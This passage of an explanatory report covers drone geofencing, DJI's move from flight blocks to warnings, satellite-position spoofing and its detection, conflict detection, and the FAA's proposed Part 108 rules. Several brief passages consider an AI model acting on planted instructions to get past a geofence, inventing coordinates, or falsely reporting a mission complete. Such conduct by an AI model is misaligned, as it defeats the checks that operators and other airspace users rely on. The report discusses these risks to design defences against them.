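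The drone also has to complete its response to a breach without interruption. ArduPilot records further breaches during the response but does not act on them, since a landing might otherwise set off the minimum-height fence. On fixed-wing aircraft, it prevents a change of flight mode by default until the aircraft is back inside the fence. This is useful when a model is flying, because the model may repeat the command that caused the breach.

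Cutting the motors is suitable only as a last resort. PX4 disables this response by default, and an operator has to change a second setting before it will work. It makes most sense when the outer boundary is next to something like a runway approach and the ground below is empty, or when the drone has a parachute. With PX4's two boundaries, the drone can hold its position at the inner one and cut its motors only if it still crosses the outer one. This arrangement follows SORA, a risk assessment method that many countries use to approve complex drone flights.

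### DJI's change from blocking to warnings

DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, has tried both blocking drones and warning their pilots. It introduced geofencing in 2013, and for more than a decade its software blocked flights in many restricted areas. It then replaced the blocks with warnings.

The early system compared the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones. In 2015, DJI began adding temporary restrictions, such as those around sports events, after a drone crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament (Fortune, 2015). Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes how the strictest zones worked. A drone inside one could not take off, and a drone that reached the border slowed down and hovered. If a drone got in anyway, it landed automatically, and the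 pilot could steer it only sideways on the way down. Pilots with a legitimate reason could apply to DJI to unlock some zones.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its American geofence zones with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator (DJI, 2025). The former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot but the drone keeps flying. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier. It extended the change to its remaining markets from 17 November 2025 (DJI, 2025) and planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026.

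DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had made geofencing compulsory in the decade since DJI introduced it. The US now required drones to broadcast their identity through a system called Remote ID, which helps police find pilots. The blocks also delayed legitimate work. A pilot could get immediate automated approval from the FAA to fly near an airport, then have to wait while DJI's staff reviewed a request to lift the block. This delay was a particular problem for emergency services. DJI's airport zones also followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's boundaries. DJI added that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures.

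The timing made some people suspicious. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any political motive.

Critics thought more pilots would now stray into restricted airspace. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the change a "remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" in a post quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). Engadget also noted that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones lighter than 250 grams, which weakens DJI's argument about it.

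The most useful criticism came from a former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News. The writer agreed with DJI that pilots are responsible, and said the zones had never truly stopped anyone because a pilot could get an unlocking code or use a hack. But the team had detected dozens of cases in which someone kept switching a DJI drone on and off, unable to work out why its motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to reach the pilot before take-off. If that account is typical, blocking worked mainly on people who did not know the rules or had not checked them.

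The FAA did not ask DJI to keep the blocks. It told Hunterbrook Media that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers".

### Incursions before and after the change

If blocking had been preventing many flights, incursions should have risen after January 2025. Several counts of incursions give different results.

The FAA collects reports of drones near airports from pilots, the public and the police. Sightings peak in warm weather, so it is fairest to compare the same months of different years. From January to March 2024, with blocking in force, there were 327 reports. In the same months of 2025, when DJI made the change, there were 411, according to The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (2025). The number fell to 320 in the same months of 2026, according to Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026). The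 near doubling in Magill's title is mostly seasonal, because the 601 reports from April to June 2026 were slightly fewer than the 617 a year before.

These figures show no large, lasting increase at airports. The rise in early 2025 followed public alarm about mysterious drones over New Jersey, which probably led more people to report what they saw. Some reports were also mistaken. When an airliner's crew reported a drone near Newark in June 2026, the FAA and the police found no evidence of it.

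Drone incursions at stadiums have risen steeply, but the rise began long before DJI stopped blocking flights. Lanier (2024), the head of security at the National Football League, told Congress that the league tracked 67 incursions during games in the 2018 season, 2,537 in 2022 and 2,845 in 2023. Dedrone, a company that sells drone detectors, counted 11,647 violations at US events and venues in 2023 and 12,624 in 2024, according to DRONELIFE (2025). In Commercial UAV News (2025), Dedrone's marketing chief used the company's figures to argue that DJI's decision made sensitive airspace harder to protect, and called for more public education and updated laws. But all these violations happened while DJI was still blocking flights, so they are better evidence of the limits of blocking than of the harm from removing it.

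*Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) reports that the US Forest Service counted 218 drones over wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. Of the 2025 total, 184 were at two Los Angeles fires that broke out before DJI's change. *FBI investigating illegal drone operations that continue to disrupt firefighting aircraft* (Castleman, 2025) reports more than 30 in the airspace around one of those fires on 10 and 11 January. A team using detection equipment there also made 49 detections and intercepts in a single day. The remaining 34 sightings in 2025 were at other fires, up from an average of about 18 a year over the previous seven years. The increase could be an effect of DJI's change, though the numbers are small. The problem continued in 2026, when a sheriff in Washington State reported 26 incursions in one day (DroneXL, 2026).

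Too much else happened to isolate the effect of DJI's change. More people own drones, and crop-spraying pilots were already reporting more unsafe encounters with them before 2025. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026) gives the share of operators reporting one as 11% in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. More detectors also find more drones. The sheriff's office in Suffolk County, New York, stepped up its monitoring with new equipment in the same month as DJI's change, according to Newsday. Some other manufacturers never blocked flights. Remote ID and fines may have deterred some pilots, although FAA (2026) lists only 18 fines for violations over three years and eight actions against pilots' licences in 2025.

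DJI's update also took effect at different times on different drones, because pilots had to connect the app to the internet and click "Update". None of the counts separates updated drones from the rest, so they can't show how many flights the blocks prevented.

An AI model that mistakenly sends a drone toward the wrong field is like a pilot who hasn't checked the map. A geofence that blocks the flight would stop it, but one that just warns would help only if the warning reached a person or the model acted on it. A model following planted instructions is more like a pilot who uses a hack to get past the geofence, and a block will stop it only if the model has no way to unlock the geofence.

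### The collision over the Palisades fire

On 9 January 2025, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft at one of the Los Angeles fires. The collision happened four days before DJI's announcement, so the change can't have caused it, though many reports linked the collision to the announcement.

According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), a drone pilot launched from the top of a car park in Santa Monica, flew at least 2,500 metres towards a fire and lost sight of the drone. The drone hit a firefighting aircraft and tore a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its wing. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft had to be taken out of service for repairs, which cost at least $65,169. NBC Los Angeles reported that the drone pilot's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed.

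It is unclear whether the fence should have stopped him. Avitt, writing for the Forest Service, describes the drone as violating a temporary flight restriction, but Moore found that the aircraft's path that day appeared to stay clear of the restricted areas. If Moore is right, even a perfect fence around those areas would not have prevented the collision. If the drone was inside one, the block may have failed because the restriction was new. Either way, the case is evidence about the limits of a map, but it is little help in judging whether blocking works better than warning.

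### How a fence fails when the position is right

A geofence can have the drone's exact position and still allow a forbidden flight, because the boundary is wrong or because something has switched the fence off. (A false position is a separate problem.)

Temporary restrictions are the most likely to be missing from a drone's map. Authorities can close the airspace around a fire within hours, but the drone's software has to download the new boundary. Hunterbrook Media quotes DroneXL's explanation that DJI's drones needed an internet connection before the flight to receive new restrictions. An agent's command server has the same problem if it loads its map once and keeps it for months. The server should record when it last updated its map and block take-off if the map is too old.

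Permanent boundaries can also be wrong, as the mismatch between DJI's airport zones and the FAA's showed. A fence that is too large blocks legal flights and gets operators used to unlocking it, while one that is too small gives them false confidence. DJI says that its map does not replace the official data. The most direct risk with the job's own boundary is that the model supplies it. If the model chooses the wrong field and the server builds the fence from the model's coordinates, every later check will pass. A person or a trusted land record should supply the boundary, and the model should not be able to edit it.

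Settings cause less noticeable failures. An ArduPilot operator can upload a fence and forget to enable it. PX4 does not recheck a mission already on board when the fence's distance limits change, even if the drone is flying that mission. It rechecks the mission when the operator uploads it again or starts mission mode. It never checks rally points, the alternative places a drone can return to, against the fence. An operator who tightens a boundary should therefore upload the mission again and check the rally points manually.

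A command from a second ground station bypasses the server's fence. The autopilot's fence can still stop the drone at the boundary if both fences cover the same area. Storing the job's boundary in both places takes little work, but the copies have to match. The autopilot's copy should also include the stopping margin, because a moving drone needs distance to stop.

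## Checking that the reported position is true

Suppose the northern edge of a geofence is 300 metres north of the take-off point, and the drone's position estimate is 200 metres too far south. The model sends the drone to a point 250 metres north. The command server accepts the command because the target is inside the fence. The autopilot flies north until its estimate reads 250 metres, but the drone is actually 450 metres north, 150 metres outside the fence. The autopilot's own fence never triggers because it uses the same estimate, and the telemetry shows that the drone has arrived. The stopping margin doesn't help because it allows for only a few metres of position error.

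### How a position goes wrong

Most drones flown outdoors get their position from a receiver that times signals from satellites in systems such as the American GPS or the European Galileo. Atmospheric delays and receiver noise cause ordinary errors in this position. PX4 gives 0.8 metres as a typical standard deviation of the horizontal error.

Buildings cause larger errors. A signal that bounces off a wall travels further than one that arrives directly, so the satellite appears further away than it is. The calculated position can then be off by many metres even though the receiver reports a good fix.

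Jamming floods the satellite frequencies with interference. A strong jammer leaves the receiver with no position, which is easy to notice. A weaker or more distant one may leave it with an inaccurate position. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes a 2024 field test in Norway in which a jammer of 1 to 1.6 watts substantially reduced an ordinary receiver's accuracy.

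Spoofing produces a false position while the receiver seems to work normally. The European Commission (2025) reports that more and more users, including some in civil aviation, have daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, often without realising it. The problem is most common around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. Spoofing also makes a drone move, because the autopilot corrects for movement that never happened. In a University of Texas demonstration, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys used a transmitter half a mile away to make a drone's receiver show a false climb, and the drone descended.

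When telemetry is stale, the drone's own position estimate may be correct, but the server and the model have an old copy of it. At 10 metres per second, a report that is three seconds old is wrong by 30 metres.

Finally, the coordinates in a command can be wrong even when the drone's reported position is right, because somebody mistyped them or the model invented them. A thousandth of a degree of latitude is about 111 metres, so one wrong digit in the third decimal place of the latitude moves the target at least that far. Testing the satellite signals will not catch this. If the model swaps latitude and longitude, the target is usually in another country and the fence rejects it, but a target with one wrong digit may still be inside the fence. The server can catch some of these errors by looking up the named place in a trusted record and comparing the coordinates.

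### Tests that need no extra sensors

The simplest tests use what the receiver already reports. Before PX4 uses satellite data, it requires a three-dimensional fix (latitude, longitude and height), at least six satellites and a reported horizontal error below 3 metres. It also checks that a parked drone's reported position isn't drifting faster than 0.1 metres per second. By default, the data must meet these requirements for ten seconds.

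These tests catch poor reception but are weak against spoofing, because the receiver estimates its accuracy from whatever signals it receives. PX4 can't detect a false position at start-up because it has no earlier position for comparison. If the operator enters the known coordinates of the take-off point, a command server can compare them with the reported position and refuse to arm the drone (enable its motors) if the two are too far apart.

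The server should next check the age of the last message, counting from when the drone measured its position, since a delayed message can look new when it arrives. A designer can calculate the age limit from the drone's speed. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second and may move at most 5 metres after the measurement, the server should reject any message older than half a second.

The server can also look for impossible jumps by dividing the distance between two reports by the time between them. If a drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second appears to have moved 200 metres in one second, at least one of the reports is wrong. This check takes a few lines of code, but it won't catch a false position that shifts gradually.

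### The innovation test

A drone also carries inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. From these and its last estimate, the autopilot predicts where the drone should be when the next satellite reading arrives. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* calls the difference between the measured and predicted positions the "innovation". The autopilot compares it with the error it expects:

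test ratio = |measured − predicted| / (*k* × *σ*)

Here *σ* is the expected error of the prediction and the reading combined, and *k* is the number of standard deviations the autopilot tolerates. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the autopilot uses a reading if its ratio is below 1 and rejects it if the ratio is above 1. Ratios below 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors.

Suppose the autopilot predicts that the drone is 100 metres north of the take-off point, the expected error is 1 metre and *k* is 5. A reading of 101 metres gives a ratio of 1/5, or 0.2, and passes. A reading of 112 metres gives 12/5, or 2.4, and fails.

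A slow drift can pass the test because the autopilot moves its estimate towards every reading it accepts. Suppose the false position moves by 0.5 metres per second and the receiver reports five times a second, so each reading is 0.1 metres further off. In a simplified filter that closes a tenth of the gap between estimate and reading each time, the gap grows to 1 metre and stays there, because each correction then equals the 0.1 metres of new drift. The test ratio settles at 0.2, the same as for an ordinary reading. After 400 seconds the position is 200 metres wrong.

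Real filters are more complicated but have the same weakness, because earlier false readings have already shaped the prediction used to test the next reading. Inertial sensors provide little protection because they measure acceleration, and a slow, steady movement involves almost none.

A drone may later accept a satellite position it first rejected. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that if the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds, ArduPilot resets its estimate to the satellite position. PX4's default mode also resets if the drone has no other source of horizontal position. This makes sense for ordinary faults, because a position based on inertial sensors alone gets worse quickly, but under spoofing the drone adopts the false position. PX4 has another mode that avoids these resets while the drone has a different source of position or speed, such as a camera that tracks the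 ground. That mode is probably better where spoofing is likely.

A barometer can expose a false change in height, and a compass can expose a false heading, but neither measures horizontal position.

### Using a camera to catch slow drift

A camera can measure horizontal movement without satellites. Software tracks features from one image to the next and combines their movement with the inertial data, a method called visual-inertial odometry. Its errors build up too, so the software normally corrects it with satellite positions. If those positions are false, the correction shifts the camera's estimate to match them, and the two no longer disagree.

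Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation*, tried to prevent this by holding back each satellite reading for several seconds before using it. Meanwhile, a detector adds up the disagreements:

*s*ₖ = max(0, *s*ₖ₋₁ + *d*ₖ − *κ*)

The value *d*ₖ is the squared difference between the satellite and camera positions, scaled by the expected error. The detector subtracts *κ* from each *d*ₖ before adding it to a running total. With a ten-second delay, Zhang and colleagues set *κ* to 17 and the alarm threshold to 15, so a reading with a *d*ₖ of 20 adds 3 to the total, and five in a row raise the alarm.

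They ran 100 simulated attacks for each setting, using PX4 and flights of about two minutes. The table shows the results for a false position that drifted at 0.5 metres per second, the slowest rate they tested.

| Time each reading is held back | Attacks detected | Average detection time | Position error with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not held back | None | – | 0.47 m |
| 5 s | None | – | 1.02 m |
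| 10 s | 96% | 8.6 s | 1.40 m |
| 15 s | 100% | 10.1 s | 1.85 m |

The table makes detection look slightly faster than it was. After the alarm sounds, the detector works backwards to find when the bad data began, and the table gives that earlier time. The alarm came about 0.6 seconds later. With the ten-second delay, the false position had moved about 4.6 metres by then, far less than 200 metres, but the delay also tripled the ordinary position error.

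About 3% of normal flights had at least one false alarm. If those flights lasted about two minutes and false alarms occur independently, a 20-minute flight would have roughly a 26% chance of at least one, which matters if every alarm makes the drone land.

There is much less evidence from real equipment. Zhang and colleagues fed simulated satellite signals through a cable to a real drone on a bench. They report two cases in detail, an attack that the detector caught with a ten-second delay and one that it missed with a five-second delay. They did not test the detector against spoofing in real flight. *Exploring Multi-Channel GPS Receivers for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on UAVs* notes that cameras work poorly in low light. They also work poorly over repetitive ground, which could include a field of uniform crops.

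### Comparing receivers and drones

A second receiver mainly protects against a fault in the first. PX4 uses one receiver at a time and switches to the other if the first fails or its fix degrades, so fitting two does not mean the autopilot compares them. Even if it did compare them, a false signal would normally reach both. Comparing receivers is more useful when they are a known distance apart, because a simple spoofer tends to make them all report the same position.

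Drones flying in a group can check their reported positions against the distances they measure between one another. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) shows that this check fails if every reported position shifts by the same amount, since the distances between them do not change. In 20 simulated runs with eight ArduPilot drones, a slow shared drift moved the whole group about 10 metres without setting off any built-in alarms.

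Park and Yoo also built a separate monitor that uses a smoothed series of innovations. In the main test, it detected all 20 attacks at each of the four drift rates but raised a false alarm in one of ten normal runs. In a further test, it missed most attacks at the slowest rates. The innovations therefore contained evidence of the attack that the autopilot's own test missed. The monitor analysed recorded data after the flights, so it would need further work before it could protect a drone in the air.

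An alarm also doesn't show where the drones are. When Park and Yoo gave four of the eight drones an independent simulated position reference, software could locate the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres. On real drones, a camera that recognises landmarks at known positions could provide the reference.

### Signed satellite signals

Galileo satellites add a digital signature to their navigation data so that a receiver can check that the data came from Galileo. The service, described in EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, has been operational since 24 July 2025. It is free and covers almost the whole world, and many receivers need only a software update to use it, according to the European Space Agency. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that by July 2026 manufacturers were building it into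 commercial receivers.

The signature makes it much harder to forge navigation data, but it does not prove that the calculated position is true. A receiver works out its position from when signals arrive, so somebody could mislead it by recording genuine signals and replaying them late. The European Commission (2025) says that receivers can reject replayed signals, though this requires a synchronised clock, and signals replayed after a very short delay may still be accepted. Unsigned signals from other systems can still mislead a receiver that combines them with Galileo. Signatures do not protect against jamming or reflections.

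### What to do when the position is doubtful

If the position is doubtful, the server should treat the geofence check as failed, even if the reported coordinates are inside the boundary. The safest response depends on why the position is doubtful.

| Problem | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful position before take-off | Refuse to arm | The drone is safe on the ground |
| Stale telemetry | Refuse new movement commands, but allow landing and return | The drone's own estimate may still be good |
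| Jamming | Land if the ground is clear, or let a pilot fly manually | The drone can't find its way home by satellite |
| Suspected spoofing | Stop using the satellite position, then land or fly manually | "Hold" and "return" would both follow the false position |
| Doubtful coordinates in a command | Refuse the command and ask a person | The drone can safely hold while it waits, if it has enough battery |

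ArduPilot's failsafe responds when two of its three confidence measures, for position, velocity and compass, exceed a threshold for one second. If the drone is in a flight mode that needs satellite positioning, it lands by default, though a pilot can still steer it sideways on the way down. The operator can choose a warning or a hover instead, but the hover controls only height, so the drone may drift with the wind. Setting the threshold to zero turns the failsafe off, so the server should not let the model change it.

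A slow drift may never trigger this failsafe, and the operator may not notice it either. The operator's map usually gets its position from the same telemetry, so it shows the same false position. Asking the operator to confirm the position on that map therefore adds no evidence. A person can check the position independently by looking directly at the drone or by comparing live video with the map.

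*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports a Duke University test of the video comparison, in which 36 people supervising simulated drones made 641 judgments about whether a drone was where the map showed it. They were wrong 15% of the time when they compared road patterns, 19% with landmarks and 20% with terrain. They had been asked to check, so the error rates don't show how often people would become suspicious unprompted.

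With errors that frequent, a video check is better used alongside the automatic tests than in place of them. It is least useful over open farmland, where there may be no road or building in view. If the operator can't see the drone and doesn't recognise anything in the video, waiting for their answer only delays the landing.

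## Detecting conflicts with other aircraft

Even with exact position data, a drone can stay inside its geofence and still hit another aircraft, because a geofence contains no information about traffic. Aviation engineers protect against collisions in three layers. Strategic deconfliction compares flight plans before take-off to prevent overlaps in space and time. Conformance monitoring checks that each drone follows its plan during the flight. Detect and avoid means sensing other aircraft in flight and steering clear of them.

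### Comparing flight plans before take-off

An operator describes a planned flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. Pilot Institute, an American company that trains drone pilots, says the FAA calls this description an "operational intent". Two blocks conflict only if they overlap in area, height and time. Two ranges of height or time overlap if each begins before the other ends.

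Suppose a farm drone will survey the north field from 10:00 to 10:20, at heights up to 60 metres. A delivery drone is due to cross the same field between 10:15 and 10:16, at 50 to 80 metres. The plans conflict because they overlap in area, in height (from 50 to 60 metres) and in time (for one minute). Removing any one of these overlaps resolves the conflict, so the delivery drone could stay above 60 metres, wait until 10:20 or go around the field.

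Operators also have to choose the size of the blocks. A 6-kilometre delivery at 15 metres per second takes 400 seconds, so a single block would close the whole route for nearly seven minutes. Six one-kilometre blocks would each close for about 67 seconds, plus a margin. Smaller blocks leave more room for other drones, but a headwind is more likely to make the drone miss its time slot.

Competing companies need a common way to exchange these plans, and ASTM's F3548 standard provides one. Each operator uses a service provider, which checks a shared index to find out which other providers hold plans nearby. It then fetches those plans and compares them with the new one. The index accepts the new plan only if the provider has the latest version of every nearby plan. Without this check, two providers could approve overlapping flights at the same moment. If two flights have equal priority, the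 later one normally has to change. A higher-priority flight, such as an emergency mission, can displace existing plans.

In the European Union's drone traffic services, known as U-space, a provider also checks each flight request against the flights already authorised in the same airspace. Police and medical flights take priority, and providers handle the rest in the order they receive them.

An AI agent that writes a complete route can submit it to be checked for conflicts. An agent that chooses one step at a time has no route to submit, so its operator must reserve the whole work area for the whole job. Either way, the approved block of airspace works like a geofence with a time limit. The command server can refuse any target outside the block and any leg that the drone can't finish before the block expires. If the agent proposes a different route, the server should get the new plan approved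 before the drone flies it.

### Checking that drones keep to their plans

An approved plan protects other aircraft only while the drone follows it. Suppose a delivery drone's flight is rescheduled to cross a field at 10:20, after another drone has finished surveying it, but a headwind delays the end of the survey until 10:22. Both drones will then be over the field at the same time, even though neither plan was wrong.

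Conformance monitoring can catch this early by comparing telemetry with the plan. At 10:15 the survey should be 75% complete but is only 68% complete. The service can warn both operators, and the farmer can end the survey early or ask for more time. The *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model*, a NASA document, groups conformance monitoring and conflict alerts with the services that keep aircraft apart during flight, rather than with planning.

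Pilot Institute also describes "target average conformance", which measures how well an operator follows its plans over a period. A regulator could use it to find careless operators, but a good average does not show whether the current flight is following its plan.

The monitor depends on the position the drone reports, so a spoofed drone can appear to be exactly on its route. The server should release a block of airspace only when telemetry shows the drone has left it or landed, not when the model reports the mission is complete.

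Neither layer can detect aircraft that don't share their plans. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents recreational pilots and aircraft builders, calls drone traffic management "strictly a drone-to-drone service" and says it is not compatible with air traffic control technology (quoted in General Aviation News, 2025). To avoid a low-flying helicopter, a drone needs some way to detect it.

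### Calculating the closest approach

Once a drone has detected another aircraft, software can calculate how close the two will come. Let *r* be the other aircraft's position relative to the drone, and *v* its velocity relative to the drone. If both keep the same speed and direction, the time until they are closest is:

t = −(r·v) / |v|²

The distance between them at that time is:

miss distance = |r + vt|

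Suppose a helicopter is 600 metres ahead of the drone and 100 metres to its left, and the two are closing at 30 metres per second. The relative position is (600, 100) metres and the relative velocity is (−30, 0) metres per second. The software finds r·v by multiplying the matching components and adding the results, which gives 600 × (−30) + 100 × 0 = −18,000. The square of the relative speed is 900. The closest approach is therefore 18,000/900 = 20 seconds away. By then the helicopter's relative position will be (600 − 30 × 20, 100), or (0, 100), so it will pass 100 metres to the left.

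A negative *t* means the aircraft are already moving apart. If the relative velocity is zero, the distance between them stays the same and the formula doesn't apply. A full calculation includes height as a third component, since passing 100 metres to the side of a helicopter is less dangerous if the helicopter is also 300 metres higher.

American aviation authorities generally treat anything closer than 500 feet (152 metres) as a near mid-air collision, so a miss of 100 metres is too close. The prediction is also uncertain. If the helicopter is drifting to the right at only 5 metres per second relative to the drone, the relative velocity becomes (−30, −5). The time to closest approach is still 20 seconds, but the miss distance falls to zero. The software therefore has to repeat the calculation with every new reading and allow for errors in the measured speed and direction.

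### When asking a person takes too long

The decision and the manoeuvre must both fit within the 20 seconds. To pass at least 152 metres from the helicopter, the drone must move at least another 52 metres to the right. If it accelerates sideways at 2 metres per second squared, up to 10 metres per second, it covers 65 metres in 9 seconds, which leaves a small margin of 13 metres.

Suppose the model takes 3 seconds to propose the manoeuvre, near the slow end of the median times that Ramos Silva and Burke measured. A person then takes 5 seconds to approve it, the deadline for a first manoeuvre in NASA's simulator. The manoeuvre itself brings the total to 17 seconds, leaving 3 to spare. But the helicopter is only 360 metres ahead by the time the person answers, so the software should recalculate the manoeuvre before the drone begins it.

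Small changes use up the spare time. The table compares this arrangement with software that starts the same 9-second manoeuvre at once.

| Situation | Time to closest approach | Model proposes and person approves | Software acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter 600 m ahead, closing at 30 m/s | 20 s | 3 s to spare | 11 s to spare |
| Same, but the person takes 10 s | 20 s | 2 s too late | 11 s to spare |
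| Drone detects the helicopter only 300 m ahead | 10 s | 7 s too late | 1 s to spare |
| Helicopter 600 m ahead, closing at 60 m/s | 10 s | 7 s too late | 1 s to spare |

At a closing speed of 60 metres per second, a drone has to detect the helicopter 540 metres away to avoid it automatically, and more than a kilometre away if it waits for the model and the person. If the model has to write a whole new plan, which took about 41 seconds in Mariano's system, even the slower helicopter will have passed before the plan is ready.

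Avoidance therefore has to be automatic, with the operator approving the rules before take-off rather than each manoeuvre during the flight. A person still has time to decide about conflicts that develop more slowly, such as two overlapping flight plans or a firefighting aircraft due in the area in ten minutes.

Designers also have to decide beforehand whether an avoidance manoeuvre may cross the geofence. Entering a neighbour's empty field is better than staying in a helicopter's path, but entering a runway approach could create a worse conflict. If designers leave this undecided, the autopilot may enforce the geofence by turning the drone back towards the aircraft it was avoiding.

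### What a drone can detect

Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that works out the aircraft's position, usually from satellite signals, and broadcasts it. Aviation regulators call these aircraft cooperative. A drone with a suitable receiver can use the broadcasts from a cooperative aircraft to calculate how close the two will come to each other.

A drone needs its own sensors, such as radar or cameras, to find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. AVweb's *Part 108's Implications for Drone and GA Safety* quotes a warning that these sensors have limited range and that weather and darkness can reduce their usefulness. As the table shows, a drone has almost no time to avoid a helicopter if its camera doesn't recognise the helicopter until it is 300 metres away.

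Drones from competing companies already share some airspace. In July 2024, the FAA authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly in the same area around Dallas without observers on the ground, using traffic management services to keep their drones apart. The approval doesn't show how often the services prevented a conflict. The FAA's strategy report *Drone Normalization* (2026) lists an evaluation of drone traffic management among the agency's achievements but gives no count of conflicts or collisions.

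DroneXL (2025) reports that two Amazon delivery drones crashed in Tolleson, Arizona, after apparently hitting obstacles. Pilot Institute cited the crash in comments to the FAA as evidence that drones should always have detect-and-avoid equipment. The crash supports requiring drones to sense obstacles, but equipment that only receives broadcasts from other aircraft would not have helped, because obstacles such as cranes do not normally broadcast their position.

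### The FAA's proposed rule for flights beyond sight

In the United States, Part 107, which covers most commercial drones, currently requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed rules for routine flights beyond sight (FAA and TSA, 2025). The main set, Part 108, would make all three layers of traffic protection part of ordinary drone regulation.

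According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, every drone would have to detect and avoid cooperative aircraft automatically. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled sites, and the FAA would have to approve each operating area. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, while larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and closer supervision.

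Further requirements depend on how many people are nearby. Pilot Institute summarises the five categories as follows.

| Category | People nearby | Requirement relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | No strategic deconfliction requirement |
| 2 | A group of 10 or more within a mile | No strategic deconfliction requirement |
| 3 | A group of 25 or more within a mile | An approved method of strategic deconfliction |
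| 4 | A group of 100 or more within half a mile | Category 3 requirements and an operating certificate |
| 5 | A group of 2,500 or more within half a mile | Category 4 requirements and detection of aircraft that do not broadcast |

Companies called automated data service providers would compare flight plans and monitor whether aircraft follow them. A companion set of rules, Part 146, would require the FAA to certify these companies and authorise each service. *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the services would have to work with one another and authenticate the data they exchange. An operator could also provide the services for itself. Operators would have to tell the FAA if a data service failed.

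Pilot Institute objected that the proposal requires too little in Categories 1 and 2, where it expects many delivery flights. The objection has some merit because two drones can collide over an empty field as easily as over a town, although the wreckage is less likely to hit anyone.

### Flight coordinators and manual control

Part 108 would replace the pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for safety across the organisation, and flight coordinators would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate from the FAA. Pilot Institute says a coordinator would need five hours' experience with the model of drone and could monitor several drones at once. A company with a delivery permit could have up to 100 aircraft.

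The coordinator would be on the loop. An industry commentator explains in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update* that a coordinator could order a change of height or an emergency action but could not fly the drone by hand. A drone designed for manual control would not qualify. The dispute over this part of the proposal is directly relevant to agent-controlled drones, because an operator who types a request to an AI agent also gives high-level commands.

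Industry groups and many operators argue that the proposal removes the last human safeguard and would ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). Vic Moss, a drone operator, told Commercial UAV News that he needs to be able to take over "if something goes wrong". Pilot Institute raised the case of a satellite positioning failure. Under the proposal, a coordinator could not respond to jamming or spoofing by flying manually.

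The FAA argues in *Drone Normalization* that automation simplifies operations and reduces "reliance on individual decisions and actions". Supporters quoted in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* say it also reduces pilots' workload and lets one supervisor oversee a fleet on routine missions. Nobody can hand-fly dozens of drones at once, so a company that wants one person to oversee many drones has to automate the drones' responses.

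The timing calculation supports the FAA's position on last-second avoidance, since a person with 10 seconds to notice a helicopter, understand the display and steer a distant drone is a poor safeguard. But the calculation does not justify banning manual control altogether. A drone that has lost satellite positioning over open water may have several minutes of battery left, and a trained pilot with a working video link could use that time to bring it back. A drone can have both automatic avoidance and manual takeover because they deal with different emergencies.

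Several proposals would keep that option. Moss and Greg Reverdiau, Pilot Institute's co-founder, suggested adding a rating to the existing Part 107 certificate. According to Commercial UAV News, the rating would let certified pilots fly drones under 55 pounds beyond their sight, up to two miles away. A related proposal in DroneXL (2025) would always keep a certified pilot in charge and allow only manual flight or simple pre-programmed routes. In its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the University of Notre Dame's Drone Response Lab asked the FAA to recognise a range of arrangements between manual and autonomous flight. It cited emergency response, where a pilot may have to make critical adjustments alongside the automation.

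### Who has to give way

Today a drone must give way to every crewed aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this in some places by giving the drone what the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) calls "presumptive right-of-way". The crewed aircraft would keep priority in any of four situations:

- It is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative.
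- It is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over a Category 5 area.

Elsewhere, the pilot of a crewed aircraft that wasn't broadcasting would have to give way to the drone. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received discussed this change.

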